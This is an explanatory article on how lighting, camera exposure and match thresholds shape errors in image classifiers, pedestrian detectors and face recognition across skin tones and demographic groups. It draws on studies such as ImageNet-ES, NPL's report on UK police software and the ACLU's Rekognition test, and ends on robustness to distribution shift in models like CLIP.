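Suppose one face reflects 40% of the light and another 10%, and the exposure is set so that a perfectly white surface in full light just reaches 255. The parts of each face turned away from the lamp receive half as much light as the parts turned toward it. The lighter face then ranges from 255 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 51 to 255 × 0.4 = 102, a span of 51 levels. The darker face ranges from about 13 to about 26, a span of 13. The shading that shows the shape of the nose and cheeks therefore covers a quarter as many levels on the darker face.

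Real cameras reduce this difference by brightening the dark tones before rounding them. They commonly do this by expressing each value as a fraction of white and raising it to the power 1/2.2. The table gives the span of levels with and without this curve, in an ordinary scene and in one with a background so bright that the camera cuts the exposure to a quarter.

| Scene | Lighter face, no curve | Darker face, no curve | Lighter face, with curve | Darker face, with curve |
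|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary background | 51 | 13 | 45 | 24 |
| Bright background | 13 | 3 | 24 | 13 |

The curve cannot reduce noise. Light arrives in separate packets (photons), and the number that reaches a pixel varies at random by about its square root. If a pixel on the lighter face catches about 400 photons, the count varies by about 20, or 5%. The matching pixel on the darker face catches about 100, and the count varies by about 10, or 10%. A longer exposure would reduce this percentage for the darker face, but at four times the exposure the brightest parts of the lighter face would clip, so no single exposure is best for both.

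### Altered files and real photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of how well classifiers handle degraded images. Hendrycks and Dietterich altered ImageNet's validation images by computer instead of taking new photographs. The test has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five levels of severity.

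Some corruptions are harder than others, so they scored each model against AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each kind of corruption, they added up the model's error rates at the five severities and divided by AlexNet's total. On clean images, ResNet50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). Under changed brightness it made 57% as many, so it kept nearly all of its advantage. Under the kind of noise that appears in low light it made 80% as many, so several years of progress had helped much less with noisy photographs than with clean ones. Averaged over all 15 kinds of corruption, the figure was 77%, and ResNet50 did better than AlexNet on every kind.

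All these images began as ordinary photographs from the web, usually taken in decent light. Baek and colleagues tested what happens when the camera itself takes a bad picture. In a dark room with two ceiling lamps, they showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen and photographed the screen with the lamps on and off, using dozens of combinations of aperture, shutter speed and ISO. They also took pictures with the camera's automatic settings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

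The table gives accuracy on the test half, which used 27 manual settings. EfficientNet-B0 is a small network that can run on a phone, OpenCLIP-h is a large vision-language model, and DINOv2-g is a larger network trained on 142 million pictures.

| Model | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
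| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the best camera settings, the small EfficientNet-B0 did better than OpenCLIP-h did with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. Automatic exposure is designed to make pictures look good to people, but the models sometimes did well on pictures so pale that a person would struggle to make out the subject.

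Training a classifier on digitally altered copies of its images, a common way to make it more robust, can improve its accuracy on ImageNet-C without improving it on real photographs. When Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet50 this way, its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 49.6% to 49.1% on the real photographs. Adding real photographs from the validation half instead raised accuracy on the real photographs to 55.8%. A developer who relied on ImageNet-C would have greatly overestimated how well the first model was prepared for bad light.

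The "best" column somewhat overstates accuracy, because the researchers picked the setting by its accuracy on the test images themselves. A screen emits its own light, so the lamps matter less than they would for an ordinary object. Automatic exposure may also handle a bright screen in a dark room poorly, which could explain why it did worse than the average manual setting for the two smaller models.

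A follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), used subjects that reflect light instead of emitting it, under six arrangements of lamps. Automatic exposure now beat a random manual setting for every model, but accuracy was far lower, at 17.6% for ResNet50 and 62.8% for DINOv2-g. The researchers then had the camera photograph each scene at all 27 settings and kept the picture on which the model was most confident. This needs no labels and raised the two scores to 43.3% and 82.9%. It takes about 2.4 seconds per scene, which is too slow for a moving car. A version that takes only the fastest shots needs 0.16 seconds and keeps part of the gain. The method also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and some models are overconfident.

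Better settings helped every model, as this explanation predicts. But in the first study, DINOv2-g correctly classified 84.3% of the automatic-exposure pictures, while ResNet50 correctly classified only 32.2% of the same pictures. Most of them must therefore still have contained enough information to identify the object. For ResNet50, the camera had mostly changed the pictures into a kind it had not learned to classify, so its errors were due to its training as much as to the light.

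### Pedestrians by day and by night

If dark surfaces lose more detail, a car's software might miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often, especially at night. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested this with street photographs from four places in the United States, using only people who appeared large enough for their skin tone to be visible. It scored eight detectors on average precision. When a detector's box had to overlap the true one by 75%, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4.

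So the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew their boxes less precisely around darker-skinned people. A misplaced box could throw off an estimate of distance, but it is much less dangerous than a missed person. The test images included only 100 darker-skinned people, and the researchers calculated that the score for a group that small could be off by 17 points. The gap was present in daytime images, and at night one detector did better on darker-skinned people, though there were only 15 of them. Wilson and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that time of day caused the gap.

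In a larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images. In the first version of the preprint, they reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 7.52 percentage points, and that the gap grew from 7.14 points by day to 9.86 at night. A later version, retitled *Bias behind the Wheel*, replaces that result with an overall gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction, which is not statistically significant. Both versions use the same detectors and the same numbers of labelled people, so the change probably comes from how the team ran or scored the detectors.

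The table gives the later version's miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors. Only one of the four datasets has skin-tone labels, so the two skin-tone rows can be compared with each other but not with the other rows.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
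| Darker-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Darkness made the detectors worse for everybody, though the night pictures also show different scenes. A small gap between men and women appeared in the dark, and it was significant for six of the eight detectors. By far the largest gap is between adults and children, and it already existed in daylight. Li and colleagues attribute it to size. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, so the camera records less of the child in any light, and the people the detectors missed did tend to be small in the picture. But the detectors may also have had few children in their training images, and the study cannot separate these causes.

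Individual detectors differed widely from these averages. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, missed 4.5% of adults by day and 7.3% at night, while a specialised pedestrian detector called PRNet missed 34.8% and 72.6%. Darkness evidently harms a good detector much less than a poor one. Faster R-CNN still missed 25.0% of children by day and 33.8% at night.

### Skin tone and missed faces

The Security Industry Association, the trade body for security companies, applies this explanation to faces. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* names variations in pose, illumination and expression, rather than demographic effects, as the "primary driver" of errors in face recognition. But the effects of light and demographics are hard to separate if a camera records some people's skin better than others' under the same light.

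*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) looked for this in 11 commercial systems that the US Department of Homeland Security had tested in 2018. The team measured how light each volunteer's face was and compared it with the similarity score between two pictures of that person. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a member of the team, said in a later talk (2021) that scores were higher for people with lighter faces, and that lightness predicted the score better than race did. The strength of the effect depended on which system had taken the picture. One matching program had scored the pictures from all 11 systems, so that variation must have come from how the systems captured them.

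Sirotin (2022) reports that in later tests by the same group, skin tone affected the scores in 85 of 158 combinations of camera system and matching software. The effect appeared among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as white, which fits the idea that the problem begins below some level of reflected light. These lower scores were not necessarily low enough to cause missed matches.

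*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) reports that photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions are a poor guide to skin tone. A face that looks dark in a picture may belong to a dark-skinned person or to someone standing in shadow, and researchers studying whether cameras record dark skin badly have to tell the two apart.

Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, avoided this problem by measuring the skin on each volunteer's temples with a colour meter. They had 624 people use two kiosks intended for travellers. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and the other of 44. They fitted a statistical model to the second kiosk's failures to separate the effect of skin tone from those of age, glasses and head coverings. The estimated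 failure rate was 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% for the darkest.

Light may not be the only cause, because the second kiosk also used an old face detector from OpenCV, a free software library. The team ran a detector of the same type on the first kiosk's pictures, where it missed 8.4% of the faces. The modelled miss rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% (give or take about eight percentage points) for the darkest. A newer detector missed no faces in those pictures. When staff photographed the same people against a grey background, with no glasses or hats, the old detector missed only 0.32% of the faces.

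Either a better picture or a better detector would therefore have prevented nearly all the failures. The face was still in the picture, probably as a fainter pattern of light and shade that the new detector could find and the old one could not. Similarly, companies' newer gender classifiers did better on the same portraits that the older versions had misclassified.

### False matches in good light

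A dim picture should mainly cause missed matches, because it makes two pictures of one person less alike. Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame found that bad exposure can also cause false matches. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) used 127,319 mugshot- and ID-style pictures with plain backgrounds and steady indoor lighting. The study measured the average skin brightness of the upper face on a scale from 0 to 255 and compared pairs of pictures showing different people.

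The software was more likely to match two different people falsely when both faces were too dark or both were too bright. For Black women, the false match rate of ArcFace, a widely used research system, rose from 327 in 100,000 for pairs of medium brightness to 487 for under-exposed pairs. For white men, it rose from 10 to 26 when both pictures were strongly over-exposed. As in the worked example above, the brightness of the skin varied less from pixel to pixel in these pictures, which left less information to distinguish the two people. When one face was dark and the other bright, scores for different people fell, so false matches became rarer. But scores for pictures of the same person fell even more, so those pairs would produce more missed matches.

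Exposure differed greatly between groups. Wu and colleagues found that a brightness of about 160 to 205 gave the best results for everyone. The table shows the share of each group's pictures in that range, and the number of false matches per 100,000 pairs in which both faces had medium brightness. The researchers set each program's threshold so that the overall false match rate for white men was 10 per 100,000.

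| Group | Average brightness | Pictures in the best range | ArcFace | Commercial program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 188 | 62% | 10 | 10 |
| White women | 191 | 59% | 36 | 53 |
| Black men | 139 | 24% | 37 | 3 |
| Black women | 144 | 28% | 327 | 26 |

Light does not easily explain the last two columns. Even in well-exposed pairs, ArcFace's rate for Black women was 34 times its rate for white men. In under-exposed pairs, the rate for Black women was 51 times the rate for white men in well-exposed pairs, so correcting the exposure would remove only a modest part of the gap. The commercial program's rate was highest for white women, who had the brightest faces, and lowest for Black men, who had the darkest.

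The "medium" band covered the middle 70% of all the pictures, so the Black volunteers' faces in that band may still have been darker on average. Wu and colleagues also tried narrower bands of brightness. In the band from 160 to 200, ArcFace separated pictures of the same person from pictures of different people best for Black men and worst for Black women, which does not look like an effect of dark skin itself.

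An earlier experiment tested skin tone directly. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, three observers rated skin tone in pairs of different people, some with high scores, where false matches occur, and some with scores in the middle of the range. If dark skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs. Wu and colleagues report that the experiment gave no clear evidence of this.

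Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lamps for each person until the face is in the best brightness range, as commercial iris scanners already control the light and check the picture on the spot. This is practical at a passport office but impossible for a street camera. It should reduce missed matches and prevent some false ones. It would do little about the large gaps in false matches between groups that Grother and colleagues found at NIST, because those gaps appeared in good-quality portraits and varied between algorithms that received the same pictures.

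## Fourth explanation: the error gap depends on how the match threshold is set

The operator of a face recognition system chooses its match threshold, and many vendors and police bodies attribute unequal errors mainly to that choice. They argue that a good system produces very few false matches for anyone if the operator sets the threshold high enough, and that a difference between two tiny error rates does little harm.

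The Security Industry Association points out that only four of the 116 algorithms NIST tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* reports that, at one strict threshold, several of the best algorithms had a false match rate of 0.003% or less for Black or Asian women, compared with 0.001% for white men.

At a false match rate of 0.001% per comparison, most searches of 180,000 faces produce a false candidate, as the earlier example showed. A police force therefore needs a much higher threshold than the one in ITIF's example, which makes it miss more true matches.

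### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

A false match happens only when the software gives two strangers an unusually high similarity score. If it tends to give slightly higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, more of those pairs will cross the threshold.

The table extends the earlier bell-curve example. Strangers in group B score one standard deviation higher on average than strangers in group A, and the first column gives the threshold in standard deviations above group A's average.

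| Threshold | False match rate, A | False match rate, B | B divided by A | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 | 13.6 points |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 | 0.13 points |

As the threshold rises, the ratio between the groups' error rates grows while the difference shrinks. A critic who cites the ratio and a vendor who cites the difference can therefore both be right about the same software.

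Real scores differ in this way. *The Effect of Broad and Specific Demographic Homogeneity on the Imposter Distributions* (Howard, Sirotin and Vemury, 2019) tested a commercial algorithm at a fixed threshold. The false match rate was more than 400 times as high for strangers of the same age, sex and race as for strangers who differed in these respects. Sex and race mattered most, probably because some features the software uses, such as nose shape, vary with sex and ancestry. NIST likewise says that false positives come mainly from anatomical similarity.

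Because people resemble others in their own group, this effect alone mainly hurts groups that make up much of the database. But pairs of strangers also get higher similarity scores in some groups than in others, and the groups with higher scores depend partly on the software. In the 2019 study, older white men had the highest false match rate and older Black men the lowest, the reverse of what NIST found for most algorithms. For ArcFace, the research system, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that pairs of female strangers scored higher than pairs of male strangers in all three racial groups it covers.

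### Amazon Rekognition and the members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition on all 535 members of the US Congress (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). It built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it with a picture of each member. The test used Amazon's default settings and cost $12.33. The software falsely matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

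Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech* mistook this share for an error rate and reported that the software was wrong about 39% of non-white members. Snow's figures imply an error rate of roughly 10% for members of colour and 4% for other members. If the comparisons were independent, the figures also imply only about one false match in every 465,000 comparisons. Even the default setting was fairly strict for a single comparison, but each search involved 25,000 comparisons.

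Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition scores the similarity of two faces out of 100% and by default reports every pair above 80%. A spokesperson said that the 80% threshold was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that Amazon guided the police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A day later, Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, gave the recommended minimum as 99%. Amazon had also repeated the test at 99% with a database 30 times as large, and Wood reported that the misidentification rate "dropped to zero".

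That result supports Amazon's main point, since a higher threshold evidently removed the false matches. But the test could not show how many true matches a higher threshold would also remove, because the people being searched for were presumably not in the database.

The ACLU (2018) answered that Amazon had changed its recommended threshold from 80% to 95% to 99% in 48 hours. In June 2017, Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions for searching arrest photographs with a threshold of 85%. In early 2019 the office was still the only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged, and it told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold" (Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined*). One of the office's slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a threshold of 99% would have hidden. The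 office said that it treated results only as leads and did not allow investigators to act on a lead alone. An Amazon spokesperson said that a police force that ignored the 99% advice was not using the software irresponsibly.

Amazon was probably right about how well Rekognition could perform at a 99% threshold. But the ACLU had measured the results a customer got with the default settings, and Amazon's advice could do little to help people in a database whose owner didn't set a threshold.

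Wood also argued that the arrest photographs may have skewed the result. That is plausible, because if Black people were over-represented among them, Black members of Congress had more possible lookalikes. The ACLU's figures cannot show how much of the gap came from the database and how much from the software. But real police databases consist of arrest photographs too, as Gizmodo pointed out, so the skew would also affect real searches.

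### The software behind the UK Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory avoided both limitations in its October 2025 report on FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the Cognitec program that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory used a balanced database and measured both true and false matches at five thresholds.

The testers had photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Some pictures followed the police standard for custody photographs. Others were selfies or came from phones and ordinary cameras, often in uncontrolled light, but nearly all were sharp and showed the face clearly. The database held about 180,000 images, almost all real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were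 not. Because no group had more potential lookalikes than another, the error gaps should mostly reflect how the software scores faces.

The table gives the results for Black and White volunteers. For the TPIR, the right person had to be one of the top two candidates.

| Threshold | FPIR, Black | FPIR, White | Ratio | Difference | TPIR, Black | TPIR, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 4.4 | 39.4 points | 99.8% | 99.7% |
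| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 9.9 | 21.3 points | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | about 140 | 5.5 points | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | – | 0.6 points | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | none | 86.9% | 91.3% |

Between 0.70 and 0.80, the ratio grew about thirtyfold while the difference shrank to a seventh of its size, the same pattern as in the bell-curve example. The ratio of 140 is very imprecise because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate, as it would be if there were only one false candidate. One more or one fewer would then have changed the ratio greatly. Still, the laboratory calculated that chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

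The figure for Black people also combines an FPIR of 9.9% for women with one of 0.4% for men at a threshold of 0.80, so dark skin alone cannot explain the gap at that setting. The rate for Asian men was 5.3%. Rates also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over about 40.

At a threshold of 0.90, the same software returned no false candidates for anyone, as the vendors' argument predicts. But it now found the right person in only 86.9% of searches for Black people (83.0% for Black men) and 91.3% for White people, compared with 97.9% for Asian people. The higher threshold removed the gap in false candidates but created one in missed matches. In a police search, a missed match may leave a crime unsolved, but it does not lead officers to the wrong person.

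A rate of zero in the test also does not guarantee a rate near zero in use, because the real database has about 19 million images, more than 100 times as many as the test. At a threshold of 0.85, the software returned a false candidate in 0.2% of test searches overall. If the formula holds for this software, the same threshold would return a false candidate in nearly a fifth of searches of 19 million images. The real database has a different mix of people, which would change the figure, but a threshold that works on a small database can be too low for a large one.

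The laboratory considers a system equitable if the groups' rates do not differ, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people affected. The second condition is easier to meet in a small test. At a threshold of 0.85, the FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to call significant. It might have concluded otherwise with several thousand volunteers.

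### Who the police search for

Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory therefore estimated how the list of wrongly suggested people would change if the police searched for some groups more often than others. The table uses a threshold of 0.70 and counts only the top candidate. The middle column gives each group's share of arrests in England and Wales, which the laboratory used as a guide to how often the police search for each group.

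| Group | Share of false candidates, equal searches | Share of arrests | Share of false candidates, searches in line with arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

White men go from the smallest share of false candidates to the largest, although the software is the same. The laboratory concludes that who the police search for can affect equity more than the algorithm's bias does.

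This is true of the make-up of the list, but the list still shows the software's bias. Black women would account for 1% of the searches and 9% of the false candidates, while White men would account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the false candidates. The laboratory also changed only the searches and kept the database balanced. A real database presumably has far fewer Black women than White men, which would further reduce the number of false candidates among Black women, but not necessarily the risk to each Black woman in the database.

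### Police chiefs raise the threshold, then lower it

British police chiefs had already tried a higher threshold a year before the report came out. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an article by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, describes the attempt, based on documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The chiefs learned of the laboratory's early findings in September 2024, and the council ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

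The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, a fall from 56% to 14% in the share of searches that return a candidate would mean about 10,500 fewer such searches a month. Whether that was a loss depends on how many of the missing candidates were the right person, which the police have not published.

On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced the TPIR by only eight points. If police probe images were equally good, most of the missing candidates must have been the wrong people, and the forces lost few real leads. But many police images come from security cameras or doorbells, and true matches on poor images may score too low to pass a strict threshold. In that case, the forces may have lost many real leads. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that the threshold may need tuning to the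 images in use.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal made it doubtful whether the technology was useful to police who would not tolerate its biases. The laboratory's figures suggest that the trade-off was real for this version of the software, but the version is old. Cognitec released it in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In NIST's tests, the company's highest false match rate for any group, that for West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024. Better software can reduce errors that changing the threshold only exchanges for other errors. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from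 Idemia.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of the laboratory's searches. In the laboratory's results, the TPIR reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the FPIR for Black women was at least 9.9%. So the "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office says the bias arises probably includes everyday use.

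Oversight bodies heard about the problem late. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before and found it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page.

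The Home Office's main defence is that other safeguards follow the threshold. A trained operator and then an investigator have to look at every candidate, and they need other evidence before they act. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of this database, though nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake. A year later, police inspectors found that some investigators had acted without enough checking, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

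### A separate threshold for each group

If one threshold gives unequal error rates, an operator could set a separate one for each group. With the Cognitec software, a threshold of 0.75 gives an FPIR of 2.4% for White people, and a threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 would give the same rate for Black people. On photographs as good as the laboratory's, the software would still find the right person in at least 96.8% of searches for either group.

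How well adjusting the threshold for one group works depends on why the error rates differ. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) measured the gap between a research system's average scores for photos of the same person and for photos of different people, relative to the spread of the scores. The gap was 6.69 for African American faces and 6.59 for Caucasian ones, so the system could tell people apart about equally well in both groups. However, African American faces tended to score higher in both same-person and different-person pairs. A higher threshold for that group would therefore correct most of the imbalance in both false matches and missed matches.

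It would not do the same for women. ArcFace scored pictures of two different women as more similar than pictures of two different men, but it scored two pictures of the same woman as less similar than two pictures of the same man. A higher threshold for women would reduce false matches but increase missed matches, which were already more common for women. Reducing both errors would require software that is better at telling women apart.

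Setting a separate threshold for each group also has practical problems. The system has to know a person's group before it searches, but the person in a probe image is by definition unknown. An officer or a program could guess from the picture, but the older gender classifiers made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women, who have the most to gain from the right threshold. Broad groups are also too crude. A stricter threshold for all Black people would mainly protect Black women and cause more missed matches for Black men, whom the Cognitec software already found least often at 0.90. But dividing people into three ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands would require 24 thresholds, and the laboratory's 401 volunteers would provide about 16 people for each. A police force would also have to defend a rule that openly treats people differently by race.

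The few search algorithms that keep the FPIR steady as the database grows provide part of the benefit without group labels. According to NIST, they stabilise the highest scores between strangers, which also reduces the differences between groups. In effect, they adjust each search separately. For a police force this seems more practical than separate thresholds for each group, because nobody has to decide which group a blurred face belongs to.

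A more ambitious approach is to remove the features that make strangers from the same group look alike. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) compared five commercial face algorithms with an iris recognition algorithm, using 333 volunteers. All five face algorithms gave higher scores to pairs of strangers of the same sex and race, but the iris algorithm did not. The team broke each face algorithm's scores down into patterns and found that clustering by sex and race accounted for only 10% of the variation on average. Removing the patterns that clustered this way brought the scores for strangers of the same sex and race closer to those for other strangers, but made the algorithms somewhat worse at telling whether two images showed the same person.

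*Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (2020), the team's slides for a NIST conference, reports that despite the loss, the best algorithm still separated people better after the removal than any of the other four had before it. But the researchers could work only with the finished scores, because the vendors keep their software private. To use the method in a real search, a vendor would have to find and remove the corresponding features inside the algorithm.

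## Has larger and broader training made object recognition reliable?

Since 2021, many leading models have trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web, far more than ImageNet contains. Their performance gives a rough test of the first two explanations. The new models should fail much less if the old classifiers failed because they were trained on too few kinds of picture, but could still depend on the grass behind the cow if the cause was that training rewards shortcuts. The results so far favour the data explanation for changes in style and picture quality, but unusual backgrounds and viewpoints still cause many errors.

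### Three tests that ImageNet classifiers fail

Every model tested scored lower on a close copy of ImageNet's test set than on the original. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them under the original instructions. On this set, known as ImageNet-V2, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could explain about one percentage point of such a drop.

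Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This counts against the suspicion that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old images, because the later, most heavily tuned models would then have gained little on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They could reproduce the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the candidate pictures, so accuracy can fall by ten points or more without fog, glare or a strange angle.

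ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, differs much more from ImageNet because its makers deliberately varied the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji gave the models only the part of each picture that contained the object. Accuracy rose by about 10% to 15% over the published figures, and by 20% to 30% when Borji tested the full and cropped pictures with the same code. The surroundings may therefore explain part of the loss in accuracy, although some of the gain may come from enlarging the object, as the crops by Janouskova and colleagues suggested.

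ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers failed on them. According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), its makers kept a photograph only if ResNet50 networks got it wrong and gave the right label less than 15% confidence. This left 7,500 unaltered pictures, which people label correctly about 90% of the time. A ResNet50 scores very low on them because of how they were chosen, so its score does not measure how often it fails in ordinary use. The set is more useful for comparing models that played no part in choosing the pictures. In tests by Janouskova and colleagues, for example, ConvNeXt and SigLIP2 were about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP2 did far better on ImageNet-A.

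### Effective robustness

A model that gets better at everything will also do better on a harder test. To find out whether it has become less sensitive to the change itself, researchers compare its score with the score they would expect from its ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), called the excess effective robustness:

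effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the scores of many models trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues found this line:

predicted accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2

Suppose model A scores 76% on ImageNet and 70% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points. Model B scores 85% and 74.2%. Its second score is what the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero, even though it is more accurate than model A on both tests. Model B is the better choice for someone who only wants correct labels on pictures like these. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out what kind of training reduces the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar pictures.

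Before 2021, few models did much better on shifted images than their accuracy on ordinary images predicted. Taori and colleagues found that some models trained on more data did, but others did not. Miller and colleagues (2021) reported the same strong link between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Adding more images of the same kind does not improve effective robustness, which is how far a model exceeds that prediction. Fang and colleagues trained models on random parts of a dataset and found that accuracy changed but effective robustness did not (*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, 2022). Xiao and colleagues had found much the same with swapped backgrounds.

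### What changed with CLIP

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with text and learned to match each image with its own text.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) compares CLIP with other models on shifted versions of ImageNet. These include sketches, clip art, and photographs with partly hidden objects or bad weather. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

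| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Share of it kept on shifted images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | up to 300 million | 73.3% | 42.3% | 31% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 85.2% | 66.2% | 56% |
| SEER | 1 billion | 85.8% | 67.8% | 58% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million | 88.3% | 80.7% | 71% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 400 million | 75.5% | 93.8% | 71% |
| BASIC | 6.6 billion | 85.7% | 97.3% | 83% |

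CLIP and ResNet-34 were two points apart on ImageNet, but CLIP was about 40 points more accurate on the shifted images. No earlier change in training had produced a comparable gain. However, EfficientNet-L2, which did not learn from captions, was about as accurate as CLIP on the shifted images because it was more accurate on ImageNet. CLIP's advantage also disappeared under artificial distortions such as blur or noise, where it kept 67.6% of its accuracy, compared with 70.9% for ViT-L and 81.9% for EfficientNet-L2.

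The three models that kept more than 90% of their accuracy on the shifted images (CLIP, BASIC and ALIGN) all learned from images and text together, and the meta-analysis lists this kind of training as one of the requirements for robustness. But all three also trained on huge and varied sets of images, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Fang and colleagues investigated the cause directly and traced CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training images. A large number of images is not enough by itself, since SEER trained on more than twice as many as CLIP and kept much less of its accuracy, though it also learned by a different method.

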